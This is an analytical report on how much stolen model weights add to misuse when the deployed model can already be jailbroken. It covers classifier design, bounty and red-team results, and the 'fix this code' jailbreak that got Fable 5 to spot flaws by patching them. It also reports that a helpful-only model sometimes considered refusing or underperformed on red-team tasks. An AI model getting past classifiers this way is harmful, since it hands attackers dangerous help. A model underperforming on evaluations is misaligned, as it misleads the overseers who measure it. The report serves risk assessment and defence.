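# How much stolen model weights add to misuse when the deployed model can already be jailbroken

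## What does an attacker have with a jailbroken service, and what with the weights?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, and the largest language models have hundreds of billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run and alter the model. Most frontier AI companies keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send the model a request (a prompt) and receive its answer. The developer sees each request and can block it. Other developers publish their models' weights for download, and these are called open-weight models.

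Someone who wants a closed model's help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon can get round the developer's restrictions either by jailbreaking the deployed model, which means prompting it in a way that gets past its safeguards, or by stealing its weights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in the *System Card* (2026) for its June models that a well-resourced state actor making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of reaching the model's unsafeguarded biological abilities, and gave weight theft as an example. It added that it did not think such actors were currently prioritising the attempt.

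Theft would matter much less if a jailbroken API already gave the same help. Older work establishes that having the weights adds risk, but not how much. Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, ranked access to AI models on seven levels, with a plain query API at level 2 and downloadable weights from level 4, and concluded that the risk of malicious use rises with access. That conclusion rests on interviews, a survey and the judgement of a working group, which don't measure the size of the increase. Brammer also reports that the weights of Meta's LLaMA model had leaked onto the open internet a week after Meta began taking researchers' requests for it in 2023.

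### The layers of a hardened service

A well-defended API has several layers of safeguards, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls defence in depth. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has all the usual safeguards.

The first layer of protection is refusal training, which makes the model itself decline harmful requests. It is the only layer in the weights.

Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that check requests to the model and its answers, and block those they judge dangerous. Fable 5's classifiers for cyberattacks have two stages. A small probe reads the model's internal activations (the signals that pass through the network as it runs) on all traffic. Anything suspicious goes to a second language model, and the two results together determine whether to block it. Anthropic sets the threshold so that the classifiers also block many requests that are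 probably harmless. Because of this buffer, which Anthropic calls a safety margin, some jailbreaks only get harmless requests past the classifiers.

When a request to Fable 5 on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry is flagged, Anthropic's own apps send it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and notify the user. On the plain API, the request fails unless the customer has turned on this fallback. Anthropic says fewer than 5% of sessions trigger the fallback.

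Account checks determine which safeguards each user gets. Since October 6, 2026, Anthropic has run its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the cyber blocks for security professionals, in three tiers. Applicants describe their organisation and their work and attest to their own security controls. Individual applicants can get only the "Defense" tier. When Anthropic checks identity, an outside firm, Persona, holds the ID document and the selfie. Ordinary subscribers may also face identity checks under a privacy policy in force since July 8, though Techzine pointed out that the policy does not specify when.

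Developers can detect a jailbreak after the model has answered. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days and runs more powerful offline classifiers over usage to find jailbreaks that the real-time ones missed. An attacker whose jailbreak succeeds can therefore still lose the account, or find that the developer has blocked the method. How much a jailbreak helps the attacker also depends on how broadly it works. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, so the attacker doesn't need a new one for each task.

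Theft removes nearly all of this. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who has a model can trivially disable its external filters, and that nobody can monitor its use centrally or recall the copies. They write about published weights, but the same is true of a stolen copy. Refusal training stays in the weights, but Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning (further training on a chosen and usually small set of data) can undo any model's built-in safeguards, so resistance to tampering can only make this more laborious.

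### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's June 2026 release comes close to a natural experiment on these layers. In April the company had limited Claude Mythos Preview, its first model of this strength, to a small group of cyber defenders. On June 9 it launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. The two have the same underlying weights, according to the system card. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that it took under three months to go from "no existing safeguards were sufficient" to a public version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also describes two configurations with identical weights.

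Results in the June card show roughly how much ability the server-side layers hold back. ExploitBench, a test built on 41 recent flaws in V8 (the engine that runs web code in Chrome), counts how many of 16 steps towards a working attack a model completes. Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 steps and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56. On a second test, which asks for working exploits of Firefox flaws, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. With Fable 5's safeguards on, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench episodes, after 27 turns on average. An ordinary Fable 5 user who triggers the fallback therefore gets roughly Opus 4.8's cyber ability, although the underlying model can do far more.

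The 407 figure shows that the classifiers can block the model well into a task, which matters for an attacker who needs the whole task finished. It is not a measure of how robust the classifiers are, because the benchmark makes no attempt to get round them.

Mythos 5 is also an imperfect stand-in for stolen weights, since it keeps its refusal training. It gave a harmless response to 97.09% of single harmful requests across 16 policy areas, about the same as Fable 5's 96.94%. To measure what a model can do without refusals, developers use a helpful-only version, which does not refuse. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version for its biology red-teaming and found that it sometimes considered refusing, or underperformed, on a small fraction of tasks. Anthropic judged the effect too small to change its conclusions, but it suggests that a developer's own measurement of the unrestricted model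 can come out slightly low.

Vetted access also creates a case between a jailbroken service and stolen weights. In August Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that the model powered one of its security products and that the verification programme would grow. A criminal who hijacked a verified account would bypass some of the classifiers without a jailbreak. That counts as API access here because the developer can still see the traffic and stop it.

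### The two routes side by side

A fair comparison holds the model, the attacker and the task fixed. Otherwise it is easy to compare an amateur using a borrowed jailbreak with an intelligence agency using stolen weights, and attribute the agency's skill to the weights. The comparison also assumes the theft has succeeded, so it leaves out how likely or expensive theft is.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists the practical differences between using a hosted model and hosting one's own. The table combines that list with the points from Casper and colleagues and the Fable 5 details above.

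| What the attacker wants to do | Jailbroken API | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt the model | Yes, as long as the jailbreak keeps working against refusal training and classifiers | Yes; only refusal training resists, until the holder removes it |
| Fine-tune it | Only if the developer sells fine-tuning, on data the developer can inspect | Yes, on any data |
| Steer it (change its behaviour by altering its internal signals while it runs) | No; the developer alone has the activations | Yes |
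| Read the logits (the raw scores behind the model's probabilities for the next word-piece) | Sometimes, if the API offers them | Yes, all of them |
| Sample in volume | Within rate limits, at a price per token, with each request on record | As much as the hardware allows, with no record elsewhere |
| Run long tasks with tools | Yes, but a classifier can stop the run midway and the developer can close the account | Yes, with no outside interruption |
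| Escape developer updates | No; the developer can patch the hole or withdraw the model | Yes, but the copy never improves either |
| Do without special hardware | Yes; an account and an ordinary computer are enough | No; a large model needs a server with several high-end processors |

Some of the API entries reflect company policy and could change. Solaiman and colleagues note that APIs can include both fine-tuning and access to logits, and Casper and colleagues add that several published demonstrations of harmful tampering used developers' own fine-tuning services. Stolen weights add less when the developer already sells those features with few restrictions.

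Two rows, hardware and updates, favour the API user, though updates also favour the thief in one respect. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B in a compressed form takes at least $200,000 in graphics processors. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Fable 5, so nobody outside the company can make the same estimate for it. A thief's copy keeps running when the developer withdraws the hosted model from everyone, as Anthropic did for some weeks in June after a US government directive. But Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 after twelve weeks, and a thief who took the weights in June would still have had only Fable 5.

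### A simple accounting model

The symbols below are only meant to make the comparison easier to follow. Nobody has measured these quantities together, and the numbers in the examples are invented.

U is the uplift of the unrestricted model on a given task, meaning how much better the attacker does with it than with the other tools available. Those other tools are the baseline, which changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this in a draft scale for jailbreak severity, using Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when nothing else could, would count as severe. The same output today scores zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same logic, the baseline includes the weaker fallback model wherever the attacker can get its help anyway, so for an attacker using Fable 5, U is what that model adds beyond Opus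 4.8.

Three things shrink U on the API route:

- r is the chance that the attacker gets a working jailbreak, given the time and skill at hand.
- k is the share of the model's ability that the jailbreak releases.
- c is the chance that the task then runs to its end before a classifier or an account ban stops it.

The API route yields r × k × c × U.

An attacker with the weights gets e × U. The factor e is 1 if they get as much out of the model as they would by prompting an unrestricted version, and above 1 if fine-tuning, steering or mass sampling gets more out of it. It can also be below 1, because a thief short of hardware may have to compress the model, and Solaiman and colleagues note that compression can reduce performance.

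The added uplift of the weights is the difference between the two yields:

added uplift = (e − r × k × c) × U

It also splits into two parts, (e − 1) × U and (1 − r × k × c) × U. The first is whatever an attacker can get from the model by having the weights, beyond what prompting can get, and API safeguards don't affect it. The second is what the safeguards were blocking.

| Invented case | r | k | c | e | API yield | Weight yield | Added uplift |
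|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effective safeguards, no extra from weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 U | 1.00 U | 0 |
| Weak safeguards | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 U | 1.00 U | 0.19 U |
| Weak safeguards, extra from weights | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.81 U | 1.30 U | 0.49 U |
| Strong safeguards | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 U | 1.00 U | 0.95 U |
| Strong safeguards, extra from weights | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.05 U | 1.30 U | 1.25 U |

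When r, k, c and e are all near 1, the added uplift is near zero, so stolen weights give an attacker little that a jailbreak doesn't. The added uplift rises if r, k or c falls. Better API safeguards therefore make the weights more valuable relative to the API, even though the danger from the stolen model, e × U, stays the same. A developer that hardens its API without also guarding its weights mostly changes which route a capable attacker will try.

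The extra harm an attacker could do with stolen weights depends on the difference between what the weights and the API yield, rather than the ratio. Suppose a developer with strong safeguards improves them again, so that the API yield halves from 0.05 U to 0.025 U. With e at 1, the weights go from being 20 times as useful as the API to 40 times, but the difference rises only from 0.95 U to 0.975 U. Someone quoting the ratio could conclude that the value of theft had doubled, when the extra harm an attacker could do had barely changed.

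The formula's r and k are not independent, because the attacker chooses which jailbreak to look for. A narrow one may be quick to find but release little, while a universal one may take weeks. The fair figure for the API is therefore the largest r × k available for the task, and r rises with every extra day the attacker is willing to spend. The formula also assumes that half the ability gives half the uplift. If the missing half contains the one step the attacker could not do alone, the other half may give none, and the weights then add more uplift than the formula implies.

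The formula also leaves out running costs. An API user pays by the token (for Fable 5, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens), while a thief pays for machines and people to run them, whether or not the attack succeeds. For a single short task, those fixed costs could outweigh a sizeable added uplift.

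## How hard is it to jailbreak a well-defended frontier model?

In the formula above, r is the chance that an attacker with a given amount of time and skill gets a working jailbreak. People who argue about r often mix up whether a jailbreak exists, how hard it is to find, and how long it works before the developer patches it.

According to the December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, its testers had by then found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tried. So news that someone has jailbroken a particular model shouldn't change anyone's estimate of r by much. The effort a jailbreak takes is more informative, because it varies between models by a factor of a hundred or more.

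### What the classifiers check

Developers have made jailbreaking harder mainly by adding safety classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains them. The team first writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of content to allow and block. The one for chemical weapons, for example, allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A helpful-only model then writes sample requests and answers for each entry. Software translates and rewords the samples and recasts them in known jailbreak styles, and another model invents new attacks. Finally, the team fine-tunes language models on all these examples, along with a large pool of harmless text so that the classifiers learn not to block ordinary conversations.

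The 2025 system had two classifiers. One checked the user's request. The other estimated, after each token the model wrote, how likely the finished answer was to be harmful, and cut the answer off once that estimate passed a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each layer contributed, using a sample of queries from their own red-teaming (paid attacks meant to find weaknesses). The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a helpful-only model, which has no safeguards, and about 14% of the time against the same model with refusal training. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The 16% is low for a model with no safeguards, probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the defences. Even so, refusal training, the only layer a thief of the weights would face, stopped very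 little here.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless-looking text. They could also get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that checked it without the request. The new classifier therefore checks the answer together with the request. Doing this for all traffic takes a lot of compute, so in the final version a lightweight probe on the model's internal activations screens everything and sends about 5.5% to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores. Fable 5's cyber classifiers have the same layout.

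### Paid attackers, and the price in blocked users

Anthropic tested the 2025 prototype with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. It invited 405 people through HackerOne and told them how the defences worked, and about 183 took an active part. They had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail a helpful-only model gave, and a report could earn up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers worked 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

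None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the grading more than weaknesses in the defences, using reworded questions or very long answers that gained points through volume. Anthropic traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a software error that kept sending text to the user after the output classifier had correctly flagged it. A real attacker would still have received the text.

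The prototype that held up against the bounty hunters refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for a commercial product. A model that blocks nearly everything is hard to jailbreak, so a robustness figure means little without the refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues then built a more usable version, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The bounty hunters never attacked that version, so the evidence for its robustness comes from automated attacks. It blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

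Cunningham and colleagues ran bounties on four successive systems, with eight target questions instead of ten. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it answered more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and as universal if it answered all eight.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk finds | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
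| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one on what it flags | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier on what it flags (final version) | 198,000 | 1 | None, in about 1,736 hours | 0.050% |

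The final version also uses by far the least compute, 3.5% as much as the separate classifiers, but its robustness figure is based on a single find. If it were as easy to break as the system in the row above, 198,000 attempts would still have produced one find or none about half the time. If it were as easy to break as the separate classifiers, the chance of that result would have been about one in nine. So there is decent evidence that Anthropic improved on its 2025 design, but only weak evidence that the last step improved robustness. The systems also guarded different models, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5.

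A footnote in the same paper reports that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third system, with substantial effort and automated tools. This finding is more relevant to a serious attacker than the bounty result. A few specialists can succeed where several hundred bounty hunters fail, so a bounty result gives r only for the bounty hunters.

Anthropic seems to accept many more false alarms on its strongest models. The 0.05% comes from a December 2025 trial on Sonnet 4.5 traffic, whereas for Fable 5 the company says only that fewer than 5% of sessions trigger the fallback to a weaker model. The first figure counts single queries and the second counts whole sessions, and some of the flagged sessions are real attacks. Still, the safety margin on Fable 5 suggests that Anthropic accepted more refusals to make the model more robust.

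### How long experts need

AISI measures robustness by how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its report compares two leading systems, released six months apart, that the experts tried to jailbreak for help with biological misuse. They broke the earlier one in 10 minutes with a technique that was already public. The later one took them more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice to take far longer.

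Those 7 hours apply to one of the best-defended subjects. In a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI said that the same model that took his team about 5 hours to jailbreak on biology took about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects (Davies 2025). Across providers, the latest models took from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. A more capable model is not necessarily harder to jailbreak. In data from a public attack competition that AISI ran with the company Gray Swan, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes gains in robustness to how much a company spends on building and testing defences, and a company can choose to spend that on some subjects and not others.

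Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". His team gets better at attacking as the defences improve, so a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours may understate how much the defences improved, but the rise also shows that practice lets experts keep up.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in 2026 AISI found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious query OpenAI supplied, including in multi-step tasks. Digital Today reported that finding it took about six hours.

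### A price for each model

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, compared companies directly in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026). The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software that combines them. Because more than 100 million combinations are valid, they drew 1,000 at random and had one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

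They tried these 1,500 attacks on each model with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they tried an attack on all 72 of a domain's requests only if it had worked on half of a small sample and then half of a larger one. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least three quarters of the 72. AI graders scored the answers. On 600 human-labelled answers, the graders counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and 23.6% of the successful ones as failures, so the counts below are more likely too low than too high.

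| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert-built attacks were universal on Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. The expert mostly made better use of weak points the random search had already found, and seldom found new ones.

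The $58 buys a jailbreak that works in at least one domain, which may not be the one the attacker needs. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, but the full report doesn't support that for biology. The expert-built attacks in biology included ten universal jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. Cyber was the cheapest domain to jailbreak on Grok 4.5, at $24.

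The $14,000 for the two strongest models is a statistical lower bound that depends on the number of attacks tested. Finding no jailbreak in 1,000 random attacks is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4 in 1,000, and $14,000 is what finding one would cost at roughly that rate. If FAR.AI had run ten times as many attacks and still found none, the lower bound would have been about ten times higher for the same models.

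FAR.AI also left out the attacks most likely to work on those two models. All of its attacks were static, meaning they didn't change in response to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues write that attacks that adapt to a live target can be particularly effective against the most robust models, but cost too much to run across a test this size. Adam Gleave, a co-author of the report, said in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. It used plain chat with no tools, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct or would have helped an attacker.

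Two tests of GPT-5.5 show how much the static restriction matters. FAR.AI ran its 1,500 attacks on that model too and found no universal jailbreak in any domain, including cyber. AISI's experts found one for cyber in about six hours. OpenAI may have changed the safeguards between the tests, so the results aren't perfectly comparable, but a clean result on the leaderboard doesn't rule out an expert finding a universal jailbreak in less than a working day.

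### From cost to r

Hours and dollars convert into r if we assume that each attempt has the same small chance of success, whatever happened on earlier attempts. An attacker with budget B, facing an average cost of C per universal jailbreak, then succeeds with probability

r = 1 − e^(−B/C)

B and C can be in dollars or hours, as long as both use the same unit. If the budget equals the average cost, r is 0.63, and if the budget is three times the average cost, r is 0.95.

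For the final version of Anthropic's classifiers, C has to be estimated from the fact that bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours. If finding one took them less than about 580 hours on average, the chance of finding none in that time would be under 5%. So 580 hours is a reasonable lower bound on the average time for people of their skill.

| Attacker and budget | Target | C | r |
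|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's toolkit, $300 | Grok 4.5, any one domain | $58 | 0.99 |
| FAR.AI's toolkit, $300 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, any one domain | $278 | 0.66 |
| FAR.AI's toolkit, $300 | Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, any one domain | Over $14,000 | At most 0.02 |
| Bounty hunter, 40 hours | Sonnet 4.5 with the final classifiers, weapons questions | Over 580 hours | At most 0.07 |
| AISI expert, 40 hours | A leading 2025 model, biology | About 7 hours | Near 1 |
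| AISI expert, 40 hours | GPT-5.5, cyber | About 6 hours | Near 1 |

Each AISI row is based on one success, so the true averages could be very different, but r stays high even if they are several times larger. If a jailbreak took 20 hours on average, an expert with 40 hours would still succeed 86% of the time. The assumption that every hour has an equal chance of success is also crude, because the chance falls as people run out of obvious ideas and rises as they learn from refusals.

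The table has no row for an expert against Fable 5, which is the case that matters most, since anyone able to steal the weights can probably also afford experts. AISI's unbroken record and the experts' success against Anthropic's third system suggest that r would be well above a half for a skilled team with a few weeks. But the classifiers have improved since, and one universal jailbreak took a bounty hunter 100 hours, so finding one could take a long time. For that team, r is perhaps 0.5 to 0.9, though this range is a judgement, not a measurement. For an amateur with a weekend, r is close to zero.

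### GPT-6 Astra and its refusals

OpenAI has put more of its recent effort into refusal training. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage over earlier GPT models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's attacker models wrote the prompts for its fixed jailbreak tests to beat those earlier models, so their low scores are expected by design. OpenAI took the useful precaution of drawing half the prompts from an attacker model that it had kept out of Astra's training. The card's jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers that OpenAI runs in production, so a real attacker faces more defenses than the tests measure.

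An attacker who keeps trying can still get past a 91.5% refusal rate. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59%. OpenAI therefore also tests the model against attackers who read its answers and adjust over several turns. The model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI reports that Astra did better on this test than its predecessors. But one unsafe answer is much less than a universal jailbreak, and OpenAI's classifiers and account monitoring have a chance to catch each attempt.

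Unlike better classifiers, Astra's stronger refusals would also slow down someone who stole the weights, but only until that person removed the refusals.

### How long a jailbreak lasts

A jailbreak that takes 7 hours to find is much more useful to an attacker if it works for a year than if it stops working the next day. The tests above record whether an attack worked at the time, not how long it kept working. The testers also generally report what they find to the developer, which shortens how long the jailbreak works.

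Developers try to patch jailbreaks quickly once they learn of them. OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks found in earlier testing and has a team on call around the clock for new reports. AISI reports that several companies have put more effort into finding universal jailbreaks and fixing them fast.

But blocking a prompt is easier than blocking the technique behind it. Timm and colleagues rewrote the public jailbreaks they collected because they expected providers to have blocked the exact wording. The rewritten versions, which used the same techniques, worked hundreds of times on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who loses one prompt may therefore find the next one faster, unless the developer has blocked the whole technique. A new model can also fix some weaknesses and introduce others. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, xAI eliminated the biology jailbreaks, but the other domains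 had as many jailbreaks as before or more.

How long a jailbreak lasts also depends partly on the attacker. It will soon stop working if the attacker posts it on a forum, but it may last much longer if they keep it private and use it sparingly. Heavy use leaves more evidence in the stored traffic that developers search.

Suppose a private jailbreak survives two weeks and the attacker's project takes three months, so the attacker needs about seven jailbreaks. If each takes 7 expert hours to find, the total is 49 hours, which a small team could easily spare. If each takes 100 hours, the total is 700, or more than four months of full-time work for one person. Patching at this speed is therefore a serious obstacle to attackers of a strongly defended model but only a nuisance to attackers of a weakly defended one. An attacker who has stolen the weights needs no replacement jailbreaks.

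### Attackers who can switch models

Most attackers have no reason to insist on one model. If Fable 5 refuses them, they can open an account with another company, which is why FAR.AI argues that the safety of all the models together depends on the weakest ones attackers can access. On the July figures, an attacker who wants a universal jailbreak for some frontier model, no matter which, has an r of about 0.82 with $100 to spend and 0.99 with $300.

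The weakest model can change over time. F5 Labs keeps an index of how well models resist attack. *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap* (2026) reports that Fable 5 entered the index at the top in August, with Grok 4.5 at the bottom. A later edition, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, lists a newer xAI model, Grok 4.7, in third place. F5 Labs is part of a company that sells security products, and its index doesn't measure how hard it would be to find a universal jailbreak. But if the index is roughly right, a company can go from the back to near the front in one or two releases, and its customers lose the easy jailbreaks when it retires the old model.

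An attacker can get a jailbroken model by switching, but may be unable to jailbreak the strongest one. They will choose the model with the highest value of r × k × c × U, where U now differs between models. In an invented example with k and c both set to 1, model A has an unrestricted uplift of 10 and strong safeguards (r = 0.05), while model B has an uplift of 6 and weak safeguards (r = 0.95). The attacker's expected uplift is 0.5 from attacking A and 5.7 from attacking B, so they choose B.

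If A were the only model, stealing its weights would add 9.5 to what the attacker could expect from the API. With B available, the theft adds 4.3. A badly defended rival model therefore makes stolen weights less valuable by making everyone less safe. If B were as capable as A, the theft would add almost nothing, however good A's safeguards were.

How much B falls short of A depends on the task. According to F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026), the latest flagship models score between about 38% and 53% on general performance, while their security scores range from 16 to 93. This suggests that an attacker who switches to a less secure model loses little general ability. But models with similar general scores can differ widely on dangerous tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 is a strong general model, but Mythos 5 succeeded about ten times as often on the Firefox test. An attacker who needs Mythos 5's ability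 on such tasks can't get it by jailbreaking a model like Opus 4.8, even if the jailbreak is free.

AISI notes that the cost of building a model with a given ability has fallen quickly, so a dangerous ability that only well-defended models have today will later reach badly defended ones. It calls the time in between an adaptation buffer, when defenders can fix flaws and governments can prepare. Anyone with stolen weights would have the ability before that buffer ends.

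## How much of the model's ability does a jailbreak release?

An attacker with a working jailbreak may still get much less help than the unrestricted model could give. In the formula above, k is the share of the model's ability that the jailbreak releases. It can be below 1 because the jailbreak works on only some of the requests the developer blocks, or because the model answers less well when jailbroken.

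### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as ransomware or sabotaging a water system, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as writing a working exploit, are everyday work for professional penetration testers, but Anthropic blocks them until it can better restrict access to trusted users. Low-risk dual uses lean towards defence, and the classifiers allow many of them but still block a large fraction. The classifiers should not block benign uses, such as debugging.

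Anthropic counts a request to find a software flaw as low-risk if other widely available models can find the flaw, and as high-risk if they can't. A high-risk request can therefore become low-risk as other models improve.

How much of the model's ability a jailbreak releases depends on how far into these categories it reaches. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only gets requests from the safety margin past the classifiers. The attacker then gets help that is probably harmless and mostly available from other tools, so k is close to zero. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later update that blocks far fewer benign biology requests, which leaves a smaller margin for a minor jailbreak to get through.

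Narrow harmful jailbreaks release more. Anthropic rates them as typically low to moderate in severity, because their narrowness limits the attacker, and calls universal jailbreaks the most concerning. But how useful a narrow jailbreak is depends on what the attacker can already do. Suppose an attack has six steps and a skilled team can manage five of them. A narrow jailbreak for the sixth step is as useful to that team as the whole unrestricted model. A beginner who can't do any of the steps would need six narrow jailbreaks or a universal one. So narrow jailbreaks help skilled attackers most, and skilled attackers are also the most able to steal weights. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* also argues that limited jailbreaks in high-risk domains are still dangerous.

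Some claimed jailbreaks get past only one layer of safeguards. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*) that he had coaxed the model past its refusals but had not beaten the separate classifiers. It added that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only public information. If Anthropic is right, k was near zero for the dangerous subjects. Someone holding the weights would have faced no classifiers, so the same coaxing would have got them much further.

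### The suspension of Fable 5

The best-known argument about k concerned a jailbreak that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found within days of the launch on June 9, 2026. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon called US officials on the evening of June 11 to share a report on the technique. Axios' sources said the report showed access to parts of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

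Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but didn't describe the threat. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received an export-control order that barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 pm.

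*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the simple technique, drawing on a blog post by Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. The researchers gave Fable 5 code with known vulnerabilities. The model refused to review the code for security issues but produced patches when asked to fix it. The researchers then turned its output by hand into scripts that tested the patches. An attacker could use the same process to spot flaws, because the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it.

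Anthropic first said that the technique had led the model to find a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. In a fuller account on June 30, it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had by then run the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

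Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, since its two best models were off the market. It also chose the comparison models and ran the tests. But anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison, and Moussouris, who had the report, thought the researchers had only asked what a normal defender would ask. In an open letter against the order, about 100 security professionals said that GPT-5.5 and several other models could review code in a similar way. They also claimed that Mythos-class models are not uniquely good at finding flaws and turning them into exploits. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Mythos 5's large lead over Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's Firefox test.

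The administration disagreed. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. On this view, a flaw in the strongest model's safeguards is alarming even if nobody has yet used it to get anything dangerous.

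Anthropic's comparison doesn't fully resolve that worry. It shows that U was about zero for the tasks in Amazon's report, because weaker models did them too, but it gives little evidence of what the same rewording would have released on harder code. A better test would compare Fable 5 under the jailbreak with Mythos 5 on software with flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. If Fable 5 found as many flaws, k would be near 1 for flaw-finding, and Amazon would have been right to worry. Anthropic's account of its testing doesn't include such an experiment, so k for this technique remains unknown.

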